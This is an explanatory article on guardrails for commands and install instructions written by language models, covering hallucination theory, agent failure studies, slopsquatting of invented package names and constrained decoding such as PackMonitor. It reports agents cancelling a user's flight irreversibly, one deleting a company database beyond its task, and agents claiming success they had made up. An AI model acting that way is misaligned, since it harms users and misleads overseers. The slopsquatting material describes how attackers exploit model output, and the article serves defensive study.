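# Guardrails for technical instructions written by language models

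## How a language model comes to give a wrong instruction, and where it can be checked

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write many of the instructions people use to run computers, networks and machines. A technical instruction is a command, configuration, program or step-by-step procedure that software or a person will carry out on such a system. Sometimes the model only writes the text and a person decides what to do with it. In other cases the model works as an agent, which means that software connects it to tools, runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it as text. A mistake in a technical instruction can delete files, cut off a network or stop a machine, so engineers add guardrails. These are mechanisms that do not depend on the model's judgment and that limit, check, contain or reverse the actions its instructions call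 for.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

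The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it assigns high probability to the text of a very large corpus.

Nothing in this loop touches the machine on which the instruction will run. Suppose someone asks for a shell command (a line of text that an operating system's command interpreter executes) to delete an application's log files once they are more than thirty days old. On Linux this line does it:

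`find /var/log/app -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

Moving one word produces this:

`find /var/log/app -delete -name "*.log" -mtime +30`

The second line deletes the whole directory because `find` evaluates its terms from left to right and reaches the deletion before the conditions. Both lines contain the same parts and look equally professional, so a reader can't tell from their appearance which one is wrong.

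Language models easily learn to write fluently because spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses pet photographs to show why this matters. An algorithm given millions of labelled pictures can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays it will always make errors, because birthdays follow no pattern. Technical instructions can depend on both kinds of information. The grammar of shell commands is regular and appears constantly in training text, while the name of the one server that holds a company's backups may not appear there at all.

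Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this intuition into a theorem about hallucination, meaning output that states or presupposes something false. They start from a sorting test. Half the items are valid texts and half are plausible errors drawn at random, and the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then has a floor set by its error rate when it sorts:

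$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. Where no pattern separates true from false, sorting them is close to random guessing, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is near one half and the floor is near 1. In a simplified model of arbitrary facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, and models seldom get them wrong.

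The result holds even when the training data contain no errors. It applies to models straight after pretraining, though, and does not make hallucination inevitable. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise prints "I don't know" never hallucinates. After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove such errors, but many remain.

### Why guessing pays

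Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess by comparing benchmarks to exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Developers use these scores to choose models, data and training methods.

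OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are those figures. The last three show the models' scores per hundred questions under different marking schemes.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
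| Score if each error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The model that was wrong three times in four ranks first if only accuracy is counted. Deducting $t/(1-t)$ points per error makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. A command that could wipe a disk presumably needs a threshold above 90%.

In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stated the marking scheme in each question and tested four leading models of late 2025. With penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. The researchers also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and the system gives no answer if the two disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut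 accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it, but it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty.

That experiment establishes the incentive but does not trace any particular model's guessing back to a leaderboard. That link rests on reasoning about how developers respond to scores. The reasoning is plausible, since nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which marks software patches by whether they pass a set of tests.

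Agents behave similarly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent stop or ask, such as a missing parameter or two conflicting records. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions properly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step before finding the problem. In one travel task, agents cancelled the user's flight, then found that no suitable replacement existed and reported the problem.

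### Right once and right every time

A model that answers a question correctly today may answer it wrongly tomorrow, and a single success in testing will not reveal this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in all. Small differences between models also became large under this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

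If each of fifty commands in a long task is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all fifty are right only about 60% of the time. Real errors are not independent, however. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, sixteen answers to the same question would all be right about 70% of the time. They were all right 92.4% of the time, because the model's failures cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from questions it failed only occasionally. Asking the same model twice exposes the occasional failures but not the constant ones.

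The 85.8% figure does not measure how often models get commands wrong, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, allowed no tools, and found that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the text-only question families, which are closer to the case of a shell command. The general point is better supported than the number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as a separate dimension, alongside robustness, predictability and the severity of failures, and concludes that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability.

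### Five kinds of failure

Harmful instructions arise in five main ways, and one incident can involve several of them.

- An invented name. The command refers to a package, file or option that does not exist, as install commands did with the npm package react-codeshift. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of executable plans, found the same fault in plans that use objects missing from the environment.
- A false belief about the system's state. The command would suit a system in some other condition. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent whose shell command fails for lack of permission and which then issues further commands that depend on the change that never happened.
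- The wrong target. The action is legitimate but lands on the wrong record, folder or server. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists agents that act on an ambiguous record without first looking up the alternatives.
- A step nobody authorised. The agent goes beyond the task, as when one deleted the database of the company PocketOS in April 2026.
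- Wrong advice to a person. The model only writes, and someone else carries out the mistaken step with their own access rights.

False beliefs about the system's state are especially hard to catch because the command itself may be correct. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents, all using models from 2025. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run and its cause. The most common cause was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, at 30.7%, ahead of missing knowledge at 24.0%.

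In one of those runs, the agent issued a `cd` command at its second step to move into a code repository. The move failed without printing an error, and the agent treated the silence as success. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory, with every command running normally, until the version-control program Git reported at step 23 that the directory was not a repository. Across all the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent also reported a success that it had made up, so an agent's final report is weak evidence of success. Among the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error.

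It also matters whether a program or a person acts on the text. Security engineers speak of insecure output handling when an application passes a model's output to another system, such as a database or a command interpreter, without validating it. Programmers can fix that defect in the application. Overreliance is a person's misplaced trust in what the model wrote. It can occur even when the application handles output correctly, for instance when an administrator copies a bad command from the screen into a terminal.

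### Valid, safe and correct

The validity, safety and correctness of an instruction are easy to confuse. An instruction is valid if the system accepts it, which requires proper syntax and names that exist. It is safe if carrying it out causes no harm that the people responsible would want to prevent. It is correct if it achieves what the person asking for it meant. Variants of the log-file command differ in which of these properties they have, assuming that nobody needs the old logs.

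| Variant | Valid | Safe | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `-name "*.log" -mtime +300 -delete` | Yes | Yes | No, most old logs stay |
| `-delete -name "*.log" -mtime +30` | Yes | No | No |
| `-name "*.log" --older-than 30d -delete` | No, `find` has no such option | Yes, nothing runs | No |

An instruction can also be correct and unsafe. If a court has ordered the company to keep its logs, the command in the first row does what the user asked but causes harm, and nobody could learn of the court order by checking the command alone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their theory, which leaves out errors that depend on context beyond the prompt and the response. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Such context often matters in technical work. For example,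 a command that is right on a test server can do serious damage on the live one.

### Where a check can act

The earliest point at which an instruction can be checked is while the model is writing it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from choosing any token that would break a stated rule, such as one requiring package names to come from a fixed list. This can guarantee that the instruction is well formed, but the model may still choose the wrong name from the list.

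Once the instruction is complete and before anything runs, a program can inspect it (a static check), a person can approve it, or a second model can decide whether to allow it (an approval classifier). A check at this point has access to the whole command, but its designers determine how much information it gets about the machine's current state.

While a program runs, the operating system can confine it to a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and processes it can reach. Administrators can also apply least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. These limits work whatever the reason for the bad command, but they do not prevent damage that is possible with the access they allow.

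After a wrong instruction has been carried out, tests and logs can reveal the error and a backup can repair the damage. Some services offer soft delete, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a set period. Recovery works only if someone notices the error in time and the mistake has not destroyed the backup too.

Some problems can be found only after work has begun. In 166 of the 263 pairs in *AgentAbstain*, the reason to stop was visible in the request or the tool descriptions. In the other 97, an agent could discover it only by using the tools. The benchmark's designers chose that proportion, so it is little evidence of how often each case occurs in practice.

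### Counting a check's mistakes

A check's false-negative rate is the share of harmful instructions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless instructions that it blocks. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful. The check blocks 18 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate is 2/20, or 10%, and its false-positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Although both rates are fairly low, 49 of the 67 blocked commands, or nearly three in four, are harmless, and whoever has to review them may well start approving blocked commands without examining them.

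Measured rates can be far worse than those. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening portion of agents' runs and judge whether each run was already unrecoverable, which tests for failure rather than harm. When given the task's requirements, the model caught 28.8% of the unrecoverable runs, a false-negative rate of about 71%, and raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of the early portions of successful runs. When given only the task's name, it caught 18.2%. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of those runs caught from 3% to 22%.

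## Install commands that name packages which do not exist

Most software uses packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. Programmers download them from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In July 2026 PyPI listed about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, an unclaimed name goes to whoever registers it first, and nobody at the registry reviews a newcomer's upload before it goes live.

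An install command such as `pip install requests` fetches a package by its exact name. The `pip` program looks up the name on PyPI, downloads the package and its dependencies, and puts them where Python programs can load them. Some packages run code during installation, with the permissions of the user who ran the command, while others do nothing until a program loads them. The JavaScript command `npx` downloads a package and runs it in a single step.

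If a language model writes an install command with an invented package name, the registry normally returns "not found" and the command fails harmlessly. Once a stranger registers the name, the same command installs the stranger's code. Slopsquatting means exploiting this by registering names that models invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The word combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names.

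A slopsquatter can put coding questions to the same models that programmers use, collect the package names that don't exist and register the ones that keep coming up, while a typosquatter has to guess which typing errors people will make. Registration is free, so the attacker pays only for the model queries. Churilov puts the cost of asking five models about 40,000 questions each at about $1,160.

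The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed early on that a package registered under a name invented by models would be downloaded. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado noticed models repeatedly suggesting `pip install huggingface-cli`, although the real tool comes inside a package with a different name. Lanyado registered the invented name with a harmless package, which was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. That total includes any downloads by automated scanners, so it doesn't show how many people were following a model's advice.

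### How react-codeshift spread

An invented package name can also spread by copying, without the model that wrote it generating it again. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, written for the security company Aikido, Eriksen (2026) traced one such name to its origin. Facebook's jscodeshift is a general tool for automatically rewriting old JavaScript, and react-codemod does the same for code that uses the React web library. A language model apparently merged their names into react-codeshift, a package that did not exist.

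The name `react-codeshift` first appeared on 17 October 2025 in a public repository of agent skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. One commit (a saved batch of changes) added 47 skills that a language model had generated, apparently without human review. At least two of them told the agent to run `npx react-codeshift`, followed by file paths that resembled those of the real tools. Other people then copied the repository. About 100 copies kept the file in its original location, one user put it into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. By January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories, none of them prominent.

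Eriksen had been searching npm and GitHub for `npx` commands that pointed to unregistered packages, and claimed react-codeshift on 14 January 2026 with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. According to Eriksen, mirrors and security scanners usually download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day and then stop, so the later downloads must have come from agents following the skill files. Those twelve downloads are weak evidence of this, since the counts don't distinguish agents from people who pasted the command. Still, if an attacker had claimed the name first, the downloads would have delivered the attacker's code. `npx` asks for confirmation before it downloads a package, but people and agents tend to approve such prompts automatically.

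Retraining the model that wrote the skills would not have removed the command from any of the 237 repositories. Checking that the package existed just before installation would have blocked the command regardless of its source, but only until 14 January, when a package with that name was created.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of how often models invent package names. The researchers gave 16 models coding tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the tasks came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

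An `import` line names a module inside a package rather than the package itself, so code alone does not always show which packages it needs. The researchers therefore collected any install commands in the output and asked each model twice for package names, once for those its code required and once for those the task required. They compared the names with complete January 2024 lists from both registries.

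Of the 2.23 million package names in the models' output, 19.7% did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Slopsquatting works best with names that recur, because an attacker can find them with a handful of queries. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Kelly and colleagues found a similar division between constant and occasional errors. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, so a filter that looks for near-misspellings would miss most of them. The 16 models also tended to invent different names,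 and 81% of the names were each produced by only one model.

### Churilov's replication in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, gives these rates of invented names:

| Model | Share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
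| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by answers, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. By mentions, all five models fall between the best commercial model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. Open models have improved the most, and DeepSeek V3.2 now matches its closed competitors. Smaller differences between the two years mean little because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while most of the 2024 names came from asking the models for lists.

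All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of four companies' models. More than half of the names differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from the same tutorials, which call a package by an informal name or by the name of its module. Attackers cannot register some names on the list, because four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to one organisation and PyPI prohibits certain names. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier, longer version of the list and reported that 41 of the names could be registered on PyPI.

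The earlier versions of the study counted too many names as invented. They relied on saved registry lists from 2025, which lacked packages published since, and they treated every imported name as a package name. Module and package names often differ in correct Python code. For example, the module `cv2` comes from the package `opencv-python`.

For the fourth version, Churilov first removed import names that belong to real packages and names that no registry would accept. A program then checked the remaining names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry on 7 November and again on 8 November. A name counted as absent only if all four checks returned "not found". If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer, and a name registered after the answer still counted as invented. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions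 fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, and the list of shared names shrank from 127 to 104.

Evaluations can also overcount by treating modules such as `os` and `math` as inventions, because these come with Python and appear in no registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report that this mistake raised the measured Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points in tests of small models. They argue that earlier evaluations made it, in which case the 2024 rates may be too high. (Churilov looked for such modules and found none among the candidates.) But the 2024 registry lists may already have contained squatted names, which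 would make those rates too low.

People occasionally register the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers who reserved the names as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

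Churilov's list of shared names sat in a public repository by accident from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. During that time, one of the 104 shared names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, practically the same rate. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

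These five models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and two of them are the smaller models in their families. They also answered from memory, whereas an agent with tools can search a registry and read the error message when an installation fails. The range of 3.6% to 5.0% therefore does not estimate how often current agents install the wrong package. The prompts have been public since January 2025, and models trained on them might do better on them than on new questions.

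### Looking up the name before installing

Registry lookup is the simplest guardrail against invented names. A program extracts the package name from the model's command, looks it up in the registry and blocks the command if the name is not there. The check is fast, uses very few resources and gives the same result every time.

Looking up a package name in the registry blocks only commands that would have failed anyway, because a missing package cannot be installed. When someone is about to run the command, the lookup therefore saves them little more than an error message. It is more useful when someone is about to save the command in a skill file or a set of instructions, where the command could remain for months until an attacker registers the name. After that, the lookup succeeds and the command installs the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues reject lookup as a defence for this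 reason.

An install command can also name a real package that is the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model for a tool to extract tables from PDF files and gets `pip install tabula`. The `tabula` package formats plain-text tables and had its last release in November 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. The command involves no attack and is valid and probably safe, but it is not correct.

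| Package named in the command | Lookup result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, and nobody has registered it | Not found | The lookup blocks a command that would have failed |
| Invented, and an attacker has registered it | Found | Malware gets in |
| Real, but made for another purpose | Found | The user gets the wrong tool |
| Real and correct, but an attacker has taken it over | Found | Malware gets in |

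In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) measured how many hallucinated package names a registry lookup misses. They ran 300 Python requests through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as a fallback. Their system looked up every package name on PyPI and passed those that existed to a classifier, which used the name and the registry's data to predict whether the package was genuine. The system flagged 179 names as hallucinated. Half of these existed on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have missed them.

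The other half were not necessarily malicious. Many were wrong names for well-known projects, such as `skimage` for scikit-image, which the classifier flagged because their registry entries looked neglected. About 82% of the classifier's signal came from two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, and an attacker could probably fake both. When the system found a flagged name, it retried with the same model and then with the larger fallback model. It ended with no flagged names for 76% of the requests. Raj and Sahu had written about a third of the requests to provoke invented names. When the small model ran out of retries, the larger one also failed in about 84% of cases, so a second model from the same family added little protection.

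Malware is common enough on npm that finding a package there is weak evidence that it is safe. In August 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 800 malicious npm packages from one campaign, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) later counted 846. A researcher who examined them thought the names were either slopsquatted or randomly generated misspellings, so it is unclear how many came from language models. The malware started when developers, following the packages' documentation, loaded them with an ordinary `require()` call, so turning off installation scripts, a common precaution, would not have stopped it.

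A high download count doesn't show that a package is safe. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Genuine packages can also become malicious. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (Elastic Security Labs, 2026) reports that attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with more than 600 million downloads a month, and planted a worm in its code. A company could stop nearly all slopsquatting by restricting its agents to a list of approved packages, but someone would have to keep the list up to date, and it would very likely have included keyv.

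### Making invented names rarer

Developers can also try to stop the model from writing invented names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by barring every name that is not on a list. But most remedies only make invented names less frequent. Spracklen and colleagues tested three such remedies on two open models.

Retrieval adds reliable information to the prompt. The researchers built a database of 65,000 statements about the uses of the 20,000 most popular Python packages, and a search program added the five statements most relevant to each request to the prompt. In self-checking, the model judged whether the packages it had named were valid. If it judged one invalid, it wrote a new answer without it, for up to five rounds. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, in this case on its own earlier answers with the invented names filtered out.

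| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, no remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| With retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| With self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| With fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| With all three | 2.40% | 9.32% |
| Coding test passed, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Coding test passed, after fine-tuning | 25.3% | 16.4% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because the model labeled most package names as valid, including ones it had invented. Self-checking also requires extra model calls for every answer. Fine-tuning reduced invented packages by far the most, but afterward DeepSeek Coder solved only half as many problems on HumanEval, a standard coding test.

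Djire and colleagues repeated the tests of retrieval and self-checking on eight small open models, with 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. On average, retrieval cut the rate of invented package names from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell by more than 20 percentage points for Ruby and Rust, but for JavaScript it rose for seven of the eight models, and by an average of 12.7 points across all eight. Testing retrieval only on Python would not have revealed this increase. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm database or with how they searched it.

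Self-checking brought the average rate of invented package names down to 25.6%. Greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, did equally well and needs no extra calls to the model. Low rates can mislead because a model that recommends no packages invents none, so Djire and colleagues also measured whether the suggested packages suited the task. Greedy decoding gave the best average balance between the two measures. When they planted made-up package names in the prompts, the rate of invented names rose by as much as 45 points, and retrieval and self-checking then held up better than any change to how the software picks tokens.

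A newer form of fine-tuning tries to avoid the damage to coding ability. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, treat different parts of the model's output differently. A program compares each package name in an answer with a saved copy of the PyPI list and sorts the answer's tokens into valid package names, invented package names and everything else. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

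$$L = \lambda_{\text{valid}} L_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_{\text{invented}} L_{\text{invented}} + \lambda_{\text{rest}} L_{\text{rest}}$$

$L_{\text{valid}}$ falls as the model gives valid names a higher probability. $L_{\text{invented}}$ falls as the probability of invented names drops below its level in the original model. $L_{\text{rest}}$ keeps the surrounding code and text close to what the model wrote before. When the researchers left it out of an early version, coding ability fell sharply. Between rounds of training, the model rewords prompts that no longer produce invented names, so it doesn't just memorise safe answers to fixed questions.

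For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the rate of invented package names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, while its average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the same 20. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not how well it carries over to unrelated tasks.

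This method has the same weakness as registry lookup. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developers save their copy of the PyPI list, the program marks the name as valid, and training makes the model more likely to suggest it. Churilov's registration rate of about 1% in six months suggests that few invented names have been registered so far, but the retrained model could suggest those names to every user.

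## Limiting what the model can write: PackMonitor and grammar constraints

Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning all left some invented package names in the models' output. Constrained decoding can eliminate them because it restricts which tokens the software can pick next.

### Masking and rescaling

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores $\ell(v)$ into probabilities:

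$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell(u)}}$$

Constrained decoding adds one operation before this. A checking program works out the set $A$ of tokens that can still lead to a permitted text, and replaces the score of every other token with minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those tokens end up with a probability of zero, and softmax rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z} \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in A} p(u)$$

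$Z$ is the total probability that the model had given to the permitted tokens. Programmers call the operation masking.

Suppose a company permits three Python packages for handling tables: `tabula-py`, `tabulate` and `pdfplumber`. Someone asks a model for a tool to extract tables from PDF files, and the model has written `pip install` so far. With made-up probabilities, the next step might look like this:

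| Next token | Model's probability | Starts a permitted name? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.83 |
| `camelot` | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| `table` | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| `pdf` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.17 |

Here $Z$ is 0.60, so `tabula` rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. If the software picks `tabula`, the model computes new probabilities for what follows:

| Next token | Model's probability | Leads to a permitted name? | After masking |
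|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| `-py` | 0.24 | Yes | 0.80 |
| `te` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.20 |

If the model ended the line here, the command would be `pip install tabula`, which installs the old text-formatting package unrelated to PDF files. The company's list does not contain `tabula`, so the mask blocks the line break and the model has to continue. The user gets `tabula-py` with a probability of 0.83 × 0.80, or about two in three.

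### PackMonitor

PackMonitor, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 at the software-testing conference ISSTA, does the same with every name on PyPI, using a list of 706,618 names.

PackMonitor restricts the model to a list of package names only within install commands, because applying the list to all text would make ordinary sentences impossible. A parser running alongside the model reads each new token and tracks whether the text is currently prose, ordinary code or an install command inside a code block. Masking starts when the parser has read `pip install` and stops at the end of that line. If the command names several packages, the mask applies to each.

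PackMonitor finds the permitted tokens with a finite automaton, a network of states joined by transitions. Each state represents the characters of the name written so far, and each transition represents a character that can come next in at least one real name. PackMonitor permits a space or a line break only after a complete name. The automaton moves one character at a time, but a token can contain several, so PackMonitor also stores the model's vocabulary as a tree in which tokens that start with the same characters share a branch. It follows the tree and the automaton together and keeps only the tokens whose characters all have a transition.

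Building the automaton for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, which is too long to repeat for each answer, so PackMonitor builds it once, saves it and loads it in 0.08 seconds when needed. For three million names, building takes 21 seconds and loading takes a quarter of a second. Without the saved copy, answers took roughly three to six times as long as with no constraint.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models with HFuzzer, a program in which a second model keeps writing new coding requests to draw out invented names. Each model went through 1,000 rounds, and with PackMonitor none produced any invented names.

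| Model | Invented names without PackMonitor | Time per answer without | Time per answer with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 1.98 s | 2.24 s |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 2.43 s | 3.01 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 1.53 s | 1.65 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 0.90 s | 1.15 s |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 0.80 s | 0.86 s |

According to the paper's summary, PackMonitor adds 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer. That holds for four of the models, but CodeLlama took 0.58 seconds longer. CodeLlama also named more packages with PackMonitor (1,514, up from 1,004), which may explain part of the delay.

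Scores on HumanEval did not change for any model. This is limited evidence, because HumanEval asks for short, self-contained functions that seldom include an install command, so the mask would rarely have switched on. The main test produced no invented names, but the design should guarantee this if the parser recognises every install command and the automaton matches the list. The experiment therefore shows that the program works as intended. It would be more informative to know what happens to the answers that would otherwise have contained an invented name.

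### Real names that are still wrong

When a model starts to write an invented name, the mask steers it to a real name with the same opening letters instead of stopping the command. Liu and colleagues give the example of `google-protobuf`, which models invent for Google's Protocol Buffers library. The package the user needs is `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, it cannot go back and has to finish with the name of a real package that starts that way.

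Masking can make the outcome worse, because a command that would have failed with an error message instead installs a different package from the one the model would have named. Liu and colleagues counted how many names were real but did not measure how many suited the task, so their results do not show how often this happens.

Like a registry lookup, masking lets through any malicious package that is on the list. An old list prevents the model from recommending newer packages, even when they are the best choice, but it also excludes names that attackers have registered since the list was saved. A list saved at the start of Churilov's study would have blocked all 25 of the invented names that people later registered, while a list updated every night would have let them through.

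Finally, Liu and colleagues tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers. They did not test agents, or the other places where dependencies enter projects, such as requirements files, container build files and the scripts that test new code automatically. The commands that spread react-codeshift used `npx` and were in skill files. PackMonitor could in principle cover them with npm's package list and a different parser, but only if the model that wrote the files had been running under it.

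### Grammars and schemas

A list of names is one of the simplest rules a mask can enforce. JSON, the text format with named fields that most agents use for tool calls, is harder because it allows brackets inside brackets to any depth. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of brackets nested beyond a certain depth. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives this as a reason for instead using context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that can refer to themselves, such as "a value is a number, a text or a list of values".

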